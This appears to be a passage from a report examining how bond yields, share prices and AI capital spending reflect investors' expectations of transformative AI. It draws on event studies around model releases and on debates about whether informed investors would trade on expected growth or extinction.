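The level of yields reflects everything investors care about, but some news about AI arrives on known dates. If yields regularly move in the same direction around those dates, that is evidence of how investors expect AI to affect the economy. This approach also avoids guessing what yields would be without AI, the guess that most affected the probabilities calculated above.

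Andrews and Farboodi studied how bond yields moved around the release of new AI models. They found that long-term yields tended to fall, mainly around releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner. Under the Ramsey rule, faster progress towards transformative AI should raise yields. If Andrews and Farboodi are right, the mechanisms that lower yields may be stronger than those that raise them, and low yields would then be poor evidence that investors expect transformative AI to be far off.

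### Thirty release dates

The July 2026 version of Andrews and Farboodi's study covers 31 releases of flagship models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these labs because the labs' models were most often near the top of Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of AI-written answers. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on the same day, so the releases fall on 30 dates, 16 of them in 2025.

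The window for each date covers 15 or 30 trading days on either side, or about three or six weeks. The days beforehand matter because outsiders often see a model early. For example, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had access to a version of GPT-4.5 seven days before its release. On a simple average across the 30 dates, Treasury yields fell by more than ten basis points at some maturities and were still lower six weeks after the release.

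A simple average counts many days more than once, though. In 2025, a typical trading day fell in nearly four of the longer windows. August 7, for example, was the day OpenAI released GPT-5 and two days after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1.

Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to deal with this. They treat each day's change in yields as a sum of contributions, one from every release whose window includes that day. The size of each contribution depends only on how many days before or after the release that day falls. The change on August 7 therefore includes the usual contribution of a release day plus the usual contribution of the second day after a release. The regression finds the contributions that best fit all the days together. Their sum over the window is the total change around a typical release.

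This solution separates overlapping releases properly only if they all have the same effect and the effects add together. Investors probably learned different amounts from GPT-5 and Grok 1.5. Andrews and Farboodi accept that the solution is imperfect but think ignoring the overlap would be worse.

### How easily chance could produce the fall

Bond yields are noisy. If they typically move six basis points a day, up or down at random, they would typically drift about 33 basis points over thirty trading days. The average change across thirty separate windows of that length would typically be about six basis points from zero by chance. A fall of ten basis points is less than twice that typical chance deviation.

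Andrews and Farboodi therefore use tests designed for small samples. In the permutation test, they pick fake release dates at random, matching the number of real releases in each year, and run the same regression. They do this 5,000 times and count how often the fake dates give a change at least as extreme as the real dates do. The test is fair if release dates are effectively random within each year, but they may not be, because a lab might rush out a model just after a rival launches one.

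The time-shift test doesn't need that assumption. Andrews and Farboodi keep the real release dates, including their clustering, and shift the record of yields backwards or forwards by up to 199 trading days, so that every release lines up with the wrong days. If yields fall much more under the correct alignment than under the wrong ones, chance is an unlikely explanation. But the test needs 199 trading days of yields after the last release, so they have to leave out the eight dates after July 7, 2025. It also assumes that yields behave in much the same way throughout the period.

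The table gives the p-value from each test, which is the probability of a result at least this extreme if releases had no effect on yields. Andrews and Farboodi looked at twelve series of yields, which makes it more likely that at least one would show a striking result by chance, so they corrected the p-values for this. The last two columns separate the releases after which forecasters expected general AI sooner from those after which they expected it later.

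| Test | Trading days on either side | All 30 dates | 17 dates when forecasts moved earlier | 13 dates when forecasts moved later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 15 | 0.039 | 0.007 | 0.976 |
| Permutation | 30 | 0.132 | 0.040 | 0.744 |
| Time shift | 15 | 0.080 | 0.030 | 1.000 |
| Time shift | 30 | 0.150 | 0.120 | 1.000 |

For all the releases together, only one of the four p-values is below the usual threshold of 0.05, and neither p-value for the longer window is close to it. Andrews and Farboodi explain that doubling the smaller of a test's two p-values gives a single p-value for that test. The result is 0.078 for the permutation test and 0.16 for the time shift, so the evidence for a fall across all releases is suggestive at best.

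### Releases that brought forecasts forward

Because a new model can disappoint, Andrews and Farboodi use forecasts on Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. More than 1,900 people there have forecast when someone will announce the first general AI system. To qualify, a single system must persuade judges that it is human in a demanding Turing test, show general robotic abilities and do well on tests of knowledge. They compare the median forecast 15 trading days before each release with the median 15 trading days after. The median moved earlier for 17 releases and later for 13.

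Nearly all of the fall in yields happened around the 17 good-news releases. Three of the four p-values for these releases are below 0.05, while the changes around the other 13 releases look like chance. Yields also fell around the good-news releases in each of three separate periods (up to the end of 2023, 2024 and 2025). However, each period has only three to nine of these releases, and the estimates are imprecise.

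A result can be significant in one group and not in another even when the groups don't really differ. Andrews and Farboodi check more directly by ranking the releases by how far the forecast date moved, ranking them again by how far yields moved, and comparing the two rankings. With the short window, the correlation for ten-year TIPS is 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement, and the corrected p-value across all the bonds is 0.003. With the long window, the correlation drops to 0.22 and the p-value rises to 0.441.

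Even the short-window result is weaker than it looks, because the check counts nearly identical windows as separate pieces of evidence. Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro came out one day apart in November 2025, so forecasts and yields must have moved by nearly the same amounts around both. Other clusters of releases in 2025 cause the same problem.

It is also strange that yields didn't rise around the 13 disappointing releases. Andrews and Farboodi think these releases may not have been so disappointing. They point to another Metaculus question, about whether human-level AI will exist before 2040. Forecasters raised the probability of this by an average of 1.3 percentage points around the 17 good-news releases, and by 0.5 points around the other 13. This is weak evidence, because the probability had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room to rise after that. The averages therefore come almost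 entirely from a few early releases. The probability rose around only three of the 13 disappointing releases.

### What investors would have to believe

Andrews and Farboodi infer changes in investors' beliefs from the fall in yields, using a model that works like the Ramsey rule with σ at 0.5. They calculate forward rates from TIPS for periods starting ten years ahead, and compare how these changed around releases with how they changed around other dates. If investors lower their forecast of growth, or their annual probability of extinction or abundance, all the distant forward rates should drop by the same amount, but if they become less sure about the permanent growth rate, the most distant rates should drop the most.

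The rates dropped almost in parallel, by 0.098 percentage points per release, so greater uncertainty about growth doesn't seem to be the reason. With σ at 0.5, each point of expected growth raises the interest rate by two points, so the drop corresponds to a fall of 0.049 points in expected annual growth. If growth expectations stayed the same, it corresponds to a fall of 0.098 points in the annual probability of extinction or abundance, which affects the rate one for one. A mixture of the two would also fit.

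Over 30 releases, these changes add up to a fall of 1.47 percentage points in expected annual growth, or 2.93 percentage points in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. The fall in growth is most of the 1.8% that Chow and colleagues assume for a world without transformative AI. The fall in probability is possible only if investors started with an annual probability of at least 2.93%. The forward rate for years 10 to 30 was about 1.5% in January 2023, so a starting probability that high implies that the rate would have been around −1.4% without AI.

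Andrews and Farboodi call the estimates surprisingly large and the assumptions behind them implausible, and look for other explanations. Investors might have revised their beliefs back up between releases, which would make the totals more plausible. But that would require explaining why investors become more pessimistic about growth when a new model is released and more optimistic between releases.

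Andrews and Farboodi can also rule out the simple explanation that investors only became less worried about extinction or less hopeful of abundance. Suppose a nominal bond and a TIPS, both paying out in twenty years, cost $40 and $60, and investors then become more confident that money will still matter in twenty years. Both payments are useful in exactly the same futures, so both prices should rise by the same percentage, perhaps to $44 and $66. The nominal bond would still cost two thirds as much as the TIPS.

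Around the actual releases, nominal bonds became more expensive relative to TIPS at long maturities, and the change is marginally significant at maturities of nine years or more. Investors must therefore have revised some belief about the futures in which money still matters. The natural candidate is their forecast of long-run inflation, which they seem to have lowered. A smaller chance of extinction or abundance could still be part of the explanation. The comparison also leaves out the liquidity premium on TIPS, and a change in that premium could also affect the relative price.

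### Checking the other explanations

Good news about AI could also lower yields without anyone expecting less growth. For example, workers who fear for their incomes might buy more bonds, owners might get richer and save more, or faster growth might make government debt safer.

The third is the easiest to check. If AI makes the US government less likely to default, insurance against its default should get cheaper. Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of five-year credit default swaps on US debt hardly moved around releases, apart from a few days early in the window, even though five-year Treasury yields fell. Corporate bond yields fell as well. If only the government had become safer, the gap between corporate and Treasury yields should have widened around the 17 good-news releases. It narrowed slightly. (This second check is less reliable, because AI news could also change how risky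 some of the companies are.)

This is good evidence against a lower risk of default, but Kung, Lustig and Paron, who proposed the fiscal explanation, rely more on other channels: lower expected inflation, a smaller term premium (44 of their hypothetical 101 basis points), and the extra amount investors pay for the convenience of holding Treasuries (17 basis points). None of these has to affect the price of default insurance, and the first two could lower corporate yields too. Kung, Lustig and Paron report that the ten-year nominal yield fell by 6.6 basis points in a three-day window around 17 earlier releases, and by 9.0 over fifteen days. Expected inflation and the term premium also fell.

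TIPS yields are a bigger problem for their explanation because they also fell around the good-news releases, with the largest falls at short maturities. Lower expected inflation can't explain a fall in TIPS yields, and short bonds carry little term premium.

Andrews and Farboodi can't test the other two explanations directly. The one about owners requires their wealth to rise, but neither the S&P 500 nor Nvidia's share price moved unusually around the releases. Testing the one about workers would require data on who buys bonds when a new model comes out. Companies' demand for loans to build data centres can't explain the fall in yields, since it would push them up.

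### Closed and open-weight models

All the models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample are closed, meaning the developer doesn't release the weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone can download an open-weight model, modify it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, studied 47 releases from late 2022 to 2025, 24 closed and 23 open. The open models came from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral, DeepSeek and others.

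Björkegren also found that yields fell around closed releases. The thirty-year Treasury yield was 13 to 18 basis points lower, relative to its trend, fifteen trading days after a release than fifteen trading days before. Around open releases, it rose by 11 to 15 basis points. The difference between the two was statistically significant in his tests (p < 0.01). Thirty-year TIPS yields show the same pattern, with a smaller difference of 15 to 18 basis points. When he combined all 47 releases, the effect was close to zero.

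Björkegren calculates that the original results for 2023 and 2024 implied a total fall of 1.5 percentage points in long-term Treasury yields, which averaged only about 4.25%. If open releases push yields back up, AI releases as a whole may have moved them very little, which is easier to believe.

It also makes the effect harder to explain. Open and closed models use similar technology, and Metaculus forecasts moved by similar amounts around both kinds of release. If investors were only reacting to the prospect of abundance or extinction, yields should move in the same direction after both, though perhaps by less for open models, which tend to be further behind the best models.

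Björkegren offers several possible reasons. Ordinary companies can adapt open models for their own use, and they may borrow to buy the computers. Investors may also expect open models to spread the gains more widely. That would fit the theory quite well, since bondholders would then expect to share in the growth, but nothing in the data favours this explanation over the borrowing one.

The rise around open releases is less certain than the fall around closed releases. It becomes hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend in yields when Björkegren uses medians, shorter windows or controls for other news, while the fall and the difference between the two groups are more robust. The windows around open and closed releases can also overlap. DeepSeek released its V2 model on May 6, 2024, and OpenAI released GPT-4o a week later, so their windows share 26 of their 31 trading days. The regression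 has to divide the same movements in yields between the two releases, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that their effects add up.

Björkegren also divided the releases by the quality of the model, its distance from the best one available, whether an open model was Chinese, and the direction in which the Metaculus forecast moved. None of these made a consistent difference. The Metaculus result conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main finding, which depends on the forecast's direction. The conflict may be smaller than it seems, because Björkegren's comparison mixes open and closed releases, whose effects could cancel out. Among closed releases alone, he finds that yields fell more when forecasts moved earlier, but he describes these estimates as extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi add 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek to their own sample, yields still fall around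 the good-news dates, but the result is less statistically significant.

### How the study has changed

The first version, in Andrews and Farboodi's *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025), covered only 2023 and 2024, because new tariffs and other US policy changes were moving markets in 2025. It included 15 releases, with DeepSeek as a fifth lab, and yields fell by a simple average of more than 12 basis points around them. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors took AI's effect on growth seriously but that recent models might have made investors more pessimistic about it.

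In September 2025 Andrews and Farboodi switched to medians, which a few extreme dates can't distort. They also corrected the first version's estimate, which equated the effect to a change of 0.132 percentage points in growth (with σ at 1) or in the annual probability of an extreme outcome. That figure came from a longer sample, and the correct one for 2023 and 2024 was 0.208. The July 2026 version uses different bonds and more releases, and its figure is 0.098. It also adds the Metaculus split by release, the regression and the time-shift test. Andrews and Farboodi now treat lower growth expectations as only one of several possible readings.

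If new models bring investors important news, sometimes good and sometimes bad, yields should move more than usual around releases, in either direction. Andrews and Farboodi expected to find this, but in the September version the movements were of ordinary size. Yields did fall more often than chance would predict. This could be because each release had a small downward effect, or because the releases happened to coincide with periods when yields were falling anyway.

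The effect has had the same direction in every version of the analysis, despite the changes in method. But the versions aren't independent, because they use most of the same releases from 2023 and 2024.

### Reasons for doubt

Thirty dates is a small sample, and some fell in turbulent times. GPT-4 and Claude 1 were released four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Three of the six dates in 2023 fell between November 3 and December 6, when investors were starting to expect interest rate cuts. The ten-year Treasury yield dropped from nearly 5% in mid-October to below 4% at the end of December, and the release of Grok 1 probably explains little of that drop. In 2025, the window for Gemini 2.5 includes the tariff announcements of early April.

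Andrews and Farboodi test how much their result depends on individual release dates by leaving some out. Dropping any one date makes little difference. When they drop two or three, yields still fall around the good-news releases, but for some combinations the fall is no longer statistically significant. Three of the dates fall within the same bond rally in late 2023, so all three might realistically have to be excluded.

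They have better answers to the suspicion that labs release models when bonds move for some regular reason. They draw fake release dates from the dates of Federal Reserve meetings, inflation and jobs reports, retail sales figures, technology conferences and Treasury auctions. The fall in yields around the good-news releases remains significant at long maturities in each case, and also when they control for stock market volatility, the mood of economic news and surprises in economic data.

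The timing is harder to defend. In the latest version, yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before the release, or two to three weeks. Early access could explain some of this, but METR had early access to GPT-4.5 for only seven days, less than half that time. Björkegren notes that a betting market on the release date of GPT-5 began to move only four days beforehand. An early reaction is possible because rumours about a model's abilities can circulate for months, but an effect that is mostly complete before the news becomes public looks much like a coincidence. Trading in Treasuries also wasn't unusually heavy around the releases.

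Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that yields fell around closed releases by more than chance would produce. It is much less likely that AI news as a whole lowers yields. The studies are too weak to reverse the Ramsey rule's prediction, but they count against a confident version of it, in which every step towards transformative AI should raise long-term yields. If that effect were large, it should be easiest to see around the good-news releases, but yields fell around those.

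### AI news in 2026

Neither study includes a release from 2026, when AI advanced much faster than in the years they cover. The evidence for 2026 is mostly analysts' explanations for market movements, and the analysts disagree.

Some believe that AI is raising yields. According to Yasmin's *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise* (2026), Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank thinks the rise may partly reflect an expected productivity boom. In October, strategists at the Dutch bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-dated yields to AI, according to The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher* (2026). They attributed most of that fifth to expectations of growth and less to technology companies' borrowing. The rise in yields from expected growth is the Ramsey effect, the opposite of what Andrews and Farboodi found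 around releases. Such estimates depend on how analysts separate the effect of AI from the effects of inflation and government deficits, which ING considers the main causes.

Two episodes in the autumn more closely resemble the event studies. On October 15, the ten-year Treasury yield fell by 9 basis points and the thirty-year yield by 10, despite two inflation reports that were worse than expected. *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields* (Yardeni 2026) attributes the fall to worries about AI and growth. If that is correct, yields fell because investors expected less growth, as the Ramsey rule predicts. But yields are noisy, and this one-day move was about as large as the average change that Andrews and Farboodi measure over several weeks.

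In early November, AI shares fell sharply because investors feared tighter regulation and fewer permits for data centres. Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, found that long-term Treasury yields hardly reacted. He argues that yields should have dropped if AI construction had been driving them up, and that government deficits are the likelier cause of high yields. This is reasonable evidence about whether companies' borrowing raises yields, but weaker evidence about whether expectations of transformative AI do, because fewer permits might delay the technology by only a year or two, which would hardly change a thirty-year yield.

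## What share prices and AI investment add

Stock and bond prices seem to imply different things about how much AI will matter. AI companies trade at very high prices, while real yields are far below what explosive growth should produce. Share prices are not necessarily the better guide, even though shares are claims on the profits that AI is supposed to bring. Investors discount those profits, meaning that they pay less today for money that comes later, and faster growth should raise the discount rate.

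### Growth and the average share

Suppose everyone learns that the economy will be twice as large in 2050 as they had expected, and that an average company's dividends (the profits it pays out to shareholders) will double too. A shareholder will receive twice as many dollars in 2050, but each will matter less to her because she will be richer. With marginal utility of C^(−1/σ), the value today of her 2050 dividend is multiplied by

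2 × 2^(−1/σ)

If σ is 0.5, each dollar is worth a quarter as much, so the doubled dividend is worth half as much as the original. If σ is 1, each dollar is worth half as much, so the dividend's value doesn't change. If σ is 2, each dollar is worth 71% as much, so the doubled dividend is worth 41% more than the original.

The same thing happens to the whole share price. If dividends grow forever at a rate g, the price is D/(r − g), where D is next year's dividend and r is the discount rate. Using the Ramsey rule for r gives

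P = D/(ρ + (1/σ − 1)g)

In the table, D is $1, and ρ is 4% so that it covers risk as well as impatience.

| σ | Discount rate and price with 2% growth | Discount rate and price with 4% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8%, $16.67 | 12%, $12.50 |
| 1 | 6%, $25.00 | 8%, $25.00 |
| 2 | 5%, $33.33 | 6%, $50.00 |

Faster growth therefore lowers average share prices if σ is below 1 and raises them if σ is above 1. In November 2023, Chow and colleagues wrote that growth lowers prices when σ is greater than one, but then that an estimate of 0.1 would make prices fall strongly. The second statement is right. The first may be a slip that arose because σ meant the inverse of this quantity in their forum post, where the statement would be true.

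Economists disagree about whether σ is above or below 1. According to Chow and colleagues, macroeconomists often assume it is below 1 and finance researchers typically assume it is above. *Interest Rates and Equity Valuations* (Gormsen and Lazarus, 2026) offers some indirect evidence. It separates movements in real rates into those caused by expected growth, by risk and by "pure discounting", such as a change in people's patience. Pure discounting explains 80% of the differences between countries in how share valuations have changed since 1990. An earlier draft, *Equity Duration and Interest Rates* (2025), found that interest rate changes due to growth expectations had only a small and statistically insignificant relationship with share returns. A σ near 1 would produce this result, at least for ordinary changes in growth. It would also mean that the average share price contains almost no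 information about how fast investors expect the economy to grow.

### AI companies and the rest of the market

AI shares can still rise relative to other shares. Suppose AI companies' part of all corporate profits is going to rise from 10% to 30%, while total profits stay the same. AI shares should triple in value and the average share shouldn't move. A commenter on an appendix that Chow, Halperin and Mazlish added to their forum post made a similar point in defence of semiconductor shares. Both groups of shares face the same interest rates, so comparing them removes much of the discounting problem. (The commenter noted that Nvidia, which makes the chips that most AI labs use, had risen by about 161% in under a year.)

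The comparison isolates what investors believe about AI companies, but as the example shows, they could expect AI profits to triple without expecting any economic growth. Like bond yields, the comparison also lacks a baseline. When Chow, Halperin and Mazlish posted the appendix on LessWrong, another discussion site, a reader pointed out that nobody can observe what Nvidia would be worth if investors expected no AI boom.

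Chow and colleagues give several other reasons to distrust share prices, and consider extinction the most important. Extinction would make shares worthless, so fear of it lowers their price, just as it lowers the price of bonds. In May 2026 the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, paid dividends of 1.06% of their share price. By the formula above, an extra 1% annual risk of extinction would cut share prices by almost half. If σ is above 1, hope of abundance raises share prices, so they might change little if investors took both possibilities seriously.

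Shareholders also may not get to keep the profits. In 2023 OpenAI had a cap on what its investors could earn, and Chow and colleagues thought it plausible that a government would nationalise a company with transformative AI. Taxation is a less drastic possibility. South Korea's prime minister has proposed linking a universal basic income to a tax on AI wealth, according to Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming*.

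The winning company might not be listed on a stock exchange either. Chow and colleagues gave OpenAI as an example. A commenter replied that Microsoft, which was about to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, might receive up to $105 billion in return, and that this should add 60% to Microsoft's value. The commenter had mistakenly treated a one-off total as annual revenue. With that corrected, the gain is at most about 6%. When Microsoft announced the investment, its shares rose by about 1%, which is within their normal daily variation.

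### What the spending implies

Companies' own spending avoids some of these problems, because a firm that builds a data centre is betting its own money on a particular use of AI. Wachter and Wachter put capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle at $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025, with $755 billion forecast for 2026. That forecast is about 2.4% of American GDP, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, though the comparison is rough because some of the money goes abroad. Wachter and Wachter's 2026 total for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was $690 billion, but by October the four intended to spend up to $740 billion this year, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (2026).

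This spending is large enough to hide weakness elsewhere. The research firm Pantheon Macroeconomics estimates that American companies' equipment investment would be shrinking without AI (reported in Edwards 2026, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative*).

Wachter and Wachter infer what firms believe from their spending. They assume that firms keep building until the next data centre would only just break even. AI equipment lasts about four years, so if the $155 billion spent in 2022 merely replaced what wore out, the five firms owned about $620 billion of equipment. They are on course to spend $2.45 trillion from 2024 to 2027, although the 2027 part is an estimate because none of them has published a forecast for that year. That is enough to replace old equipment and multiply the stock by about 2.7. In the model, the best amount of equipment to own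 rises in proportion to productivity, so firms must think that productivity in the AI sector has risen by the same factor.

This jump alone would add only about 5% to GDP by 2030, because AI started at about 3% of the economy. Wachter and Wachter then add an even chance of another such jump in 2029, and again in 2030. These odds represent maximum uncertainty and don't come from the spending data. One more jump would raise the gain to 20%, and two would raise it to 58%, or about 8% a year from 2024. They call the two-jump case the singularity, but its growth is still far below 30% a year.

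Their long-run growth rate of about 7% a year depends on share prices as well as investment. They take a real discount rate of 8%, roughly the sum of the 2.7% yield on thirty-year TIPS in May and an assumed 5% premium for the risk of holding shares. Subtracting the 1.06% dividend yield leaves growth of about 7%. A 3% premium would give growth of less than 5%. Many companies also return money to shareholders by buying back shares, which lowers the dividend yield even if the economy won't grow any faster.

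The 7% is also an average over very different futures, and it applies to the AI sector until that sector dominates the economy. If no further jump comes by 2030, AI adds an average of 30% to GDP by 2050. But in 44% of Wachter and Wachter's simulations, no jump comes between 2030 and 2050 either, and AI adds about 5%.

All this assumes that the firms have judged their investments well. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the spending could be a bubble, like the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, or a race in which several firms each build for customers that only one of them can win. Their model also holds output in the rest of the economy fixed, so any revenue that AI firms take from other companies counts as growth. The spending is good evidence that a few firms expect very large profits, but much weaker evidence about GDP growth.

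### Shares as insurance

People might also buy AI shares because they are afraid of AI. In the model by Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, a sudden advance raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical investor's share of it, so she ends up with 25% less. AI companies' part of all dividends more than doubles at the same time, from 15% to 32%. AI shares therefore pay most in the future where she most needs the money, which makes them worth buying even at a high price. (Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper from a short outline. Chen's preface identifies an error in one proposition, but it concerns when people would want to block AI development and doesn't affect the prices.)

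The table shows how many years' worth of dividends a share costs in Chen's model.

| Annual chance of the advance | Chance that it causes extinction | AI shares | Other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% annual chance of a disaster for ordinary investors is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others, relative to their dividends. Other shares also get more expensive as the risk rises. The risk of extinction reduces the premium on AI shares, because they can't insure investors against a disaster that kills them.

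The effect depends on ordinary investors being unable to buy the best insurance, because founders and early investors own much of the AI industry and some of the companies that will matter may not exist yet. Chen finds that the premium would largely disappear if ordinary investors could buy those stakes too. If this effect is an important reason for high AI share prices, the premium should shrink as private AI companies list their shares.

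Investors who fear the advance should also want safe bonds. Under Chen's assumptions, a 1% annual chance of the advance without extinction would lower the safe interest rate by about 2.1 percentage points (our calculation, not the paper's). Real yields have risen since 2023, so if many people are buying safe bonds as insurance, something else must be raising yields by more than those purchases lower them.

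### Share prices around releases

If new models changed investors' expectations of AI profits, Nvidia's shares should react. But in Andrews and Farboodi's study, neither Nvidia nor the S&P 500 moved unusually around releases, apart from short periods early in the window. This held whether a release brought forecasts of general AI forward or pushed them back.

We would expect this for the S&P 500 if σ is near 1, because higher profits and higher discount rates would cancel out. That explanation doesn't work as well for Nvidia, which should gain relative to other companies. But Nvidia's shares are very volatile. If they typically move 3% a day, the average change over thirty separate sixty-day windows would usually be about 4% away from zero by chance, so the study could easily have missed a reaction of a few per cent.

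### High share prices with moderate real rates

AI companies could become enormously valuable without much effect on interest rates. If their annual profits rose by $1.5 trillion over the next ten years, the added profits would be worth $30 trillion at twenty times earnings. Yet $1.5 trillion is less than 5% of American GDP. Even if all of it were new output, it would add only about half a percentage point a year to growth. Based on the average coefficient from the cross-country regressions, that would raise real rates by about a quarter of a point.

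In the Mercatus Center interview, Halperin said it was entirely plausible that the next few years would resemble the dot-com boom, with AI companies' revenue growing very fast but the economy growing far less than 30% a year.

Investors may also be too optimistic about AI companies, as they are for a time in Caballero's model, but this is hard to test. According to *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an AI share may look expensive because the market has mispriced it, or because the analyst's model has left out the company's chances to expand or misjudged its risk.

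Share prices are some evidence of why real yields have risen. Gormsen and Lazarus estimate that an extra percentage point of pure discounting lowers American share prices by about 20%. If pure discounting explained the whole 1.9-point rise in the thirty-year real yield since January 2023, share prices should have fallen by about a third, other things equal. Instead, the S&P 500 is very expensive relative to its dividends. Higher growth expectations could explain why yields rose without lowering share prices. So could a higher term premium, which affects long bonds more directly than shares.

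Booming AI shares are therefore compatible with a real yield of about 3%, because large profits for a few companies are enough to justify high share prices, even without explosive growth across the whole economy. The combination is harder to reconcile with a widespread belief that extinction is likely soon, since that belief should make both shares and bonds cheap.

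## Whether investors who expect advanced AI would move bond yields

Even if only a few investors have good reason to expect transformative AI soon, the efficient market hypothesis predicts that they will trade on that expectation until bond prices reflect what they know. Whether they would do so depends on how much they could earn from the trade and when they would receive the money.

### Betting on higher yields

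The direct way to bet on higher yields is to sell long-term bonds short. The investor borrows a bond, sells it, and later buys one back to return to the lender. Suppose an inflation-linked bond pays $100 in today's purchasing power after thirty years and nothing before that. At a yield of 2.5%, it costs $47.67. If the yield jumps to 4.5%, the price drops to $26.70, and the investor keeps the difference, which is 44% of the sale price.

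Halperin and colleagues suggested shorting LTPZ, a fund that holds long-dated TIPS, and calculated that a rise of three percentage points in yields would cut its value by 60%. The true figure is nearer 45%, because each further rise takes less off a price that has already fallen. They also mentioned a fund that bets against Treasuries with borrowed money and might return 162% in the same event. That would be a superb return over one year, but over ten years it is about 10% a year, roughly what shares have returned. One critic pointed out that the fund had lost about 85% of its value over the previous decade.

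Waiting is expensive for the short seller even if the yield stays at 2.5%. The bond gains value as its maturity gets closer, and after ten years it costs $61.03, so she must pay 28% more than she received to buy it back. Interest on the cash from her sale covers some of this, but she also owes a fee to whoever lent her the bond. A reader who looked into shorting LTPZ in early 2023 found fees of 4 to 6.44% a year. The reader then spent nearly two months trying to sell interest rate futures for December 2032, found no buyer, and settled for 2029.

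Yields can also fall before they rise. A drop from 2.5% to 1.5% would raise the price of the thirty-year bond by a third, and the short seller's broker might force her to close the trade at a loss years before her forecast came true.

The other bet is to take out a long-term loan at a fixed rate. It can pay off even if yields never move, because the borrower has the money now and the last repayments fall due when she expects to be dead or rich. But hardly anyone will lend a large sum for fifteen years or more without security, so in practice the loan has to be a mortgage, and the payments start at once. On a thirty-year mortgage at 6%, a borrower pays 72% of the original sum in the first ten years and still owes 84% of it. If the world ended then, she would escape the remaining debt, but only after making those large payments.

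By December 2026, a thirty-year inflation-linked bond sold short when the forum post came out in January 2023 would have cost about a third less to buy back, in real terms. Most of that gain probably had little to do with AI, so it doesn't show that informed investors can correct a mistaken price.

### A profit that arrives too late

Jakob (2023), in *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines*, argues that investors who expect transformative AI have no reason to make these trades for profit, because by the time they are proved right they will be either dead or too rich for the profits to matter.

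He imagines a machine that costs a dollar and pays out $100 one day after transformative AI arrives. Whoever owns the machine on the last day before AI arrives gets nothing of value from it. So nobody would pay for it on that day, which means nobody would pay for it the day before, and so on back to the present. A buyer could profit only by reselling it to someone more foolish.

On this view, someone who expects advanced AI should simply spend more, but her spending is too small to move interest rates. Jakob puts the world's assets at $500 trillion or more and its annual saving at a quarter to a third of world output. He estimates that tens of millions of people would have to save less before interest rates moved. Interest rates would then reflect the expectations of upper-middle-class consumers in America and Europe rather than those of the best-informed investors.

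The tens of millions would only have to want to spend more for world rates to move. As in the harvest economy, their spending itself wouldn't have to change. But Jakob is right that a few people wanting to spend more won't move world rates, however good their reasons.

His argument is weaker for abundance than for extinction. The machine pays out after an overnight leap to enormous wealth, but even 30% annual growth makes people rich gradually. With σ = 1, after three years of such growth an extra dollar is still worth 46% as much to them as it was at the start. By then everyone could see the boom and yields should have risen sharply, so the short seller would collect her profit while it was still useful.

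Caleb Maresca, who later modeled AI and interest rates, made the related point in the comments that a profit after AI arrives could be worth having, because even very rich people might want to be richer than others for the prestige or political influence. Jakob answered that his critics can't claim both that yields will rise and that money will keep its value, because yields are supposed to rise as a result of money losing its value. This answers someone who thinks money will keep all its value. But if a dollar loses half its value over a few years, yields have to rise a lot and the profit is still worth collecting.

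Extinction is different because traders who expect it have little reason to bet on it, as the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued in the comments on Halperin and colleagues' post. In his example, bond traders become convinced, a week before the end, that everyone is about to die. They take a holiday instead of betting on it, because they would be dead if they were right and would look foolish and lose their jobs if they were wrong.

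Traders usually correct a wrong price because they expect to profit when a later event proves them right, but nobody could collect that profit after extinction. Yudkowsky concludes that low yields are evidence only that investors won't become convinced, in the next few years, that they are going to die. He thinks markets would handle even an asteroid better, because everyone could agree in advance that it was coming.

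### Persuading other investors in time

Halperin and colleagues reply that the trade pays off earlier, when other investors change their minds. They also say the objection would count against any bet that an asset is mispriced, because the investor making it always believes she has noticed something others haven't and needs the price to correct eventually.

However, an investor who expects extinction can profit only if other investors are persuaded to expect it too, whereas an underestimated company's profits will show up in its accounts even if nobody was persuaded beforehand.

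But the short seller can profit even if others come to see only a moderate risk of extinction. If investors believe there is a probability P of extinction before a bond matures, the bond's price falls by a fraction P. The table, calculated for this report, shows her gain in today's money if she shorts $100 of bonds, waiting costs her 2% a year after interest on her cash, and nothing else affects yields.

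| Years until other investors change their minds | They come to see a 10% risk | They come to see a 20% risk | They come to see a 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $6 | $17 | $48 |
| 5 | $1 | $12 | $45 |
| 10 | −$10 | $2 | $39 |

The trade pays well even after a long wait if other investors become seriously alarmed, but it barely pays if they become only mildly worried. After ten years, they would have to put the risk at about 18% for the donor to break even, and she would still need time to spend the money.

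Joel Becker, another commenter, found it odd to be sure both that AI is coming and that nobody else will notice. He added that an investor who had made the bet could try to persuade others. A sudden catastrophe might give people no warning, and Halperin and colleagues accept that the trade looks worse to someone who expects one and doubts that markets absorb information well.

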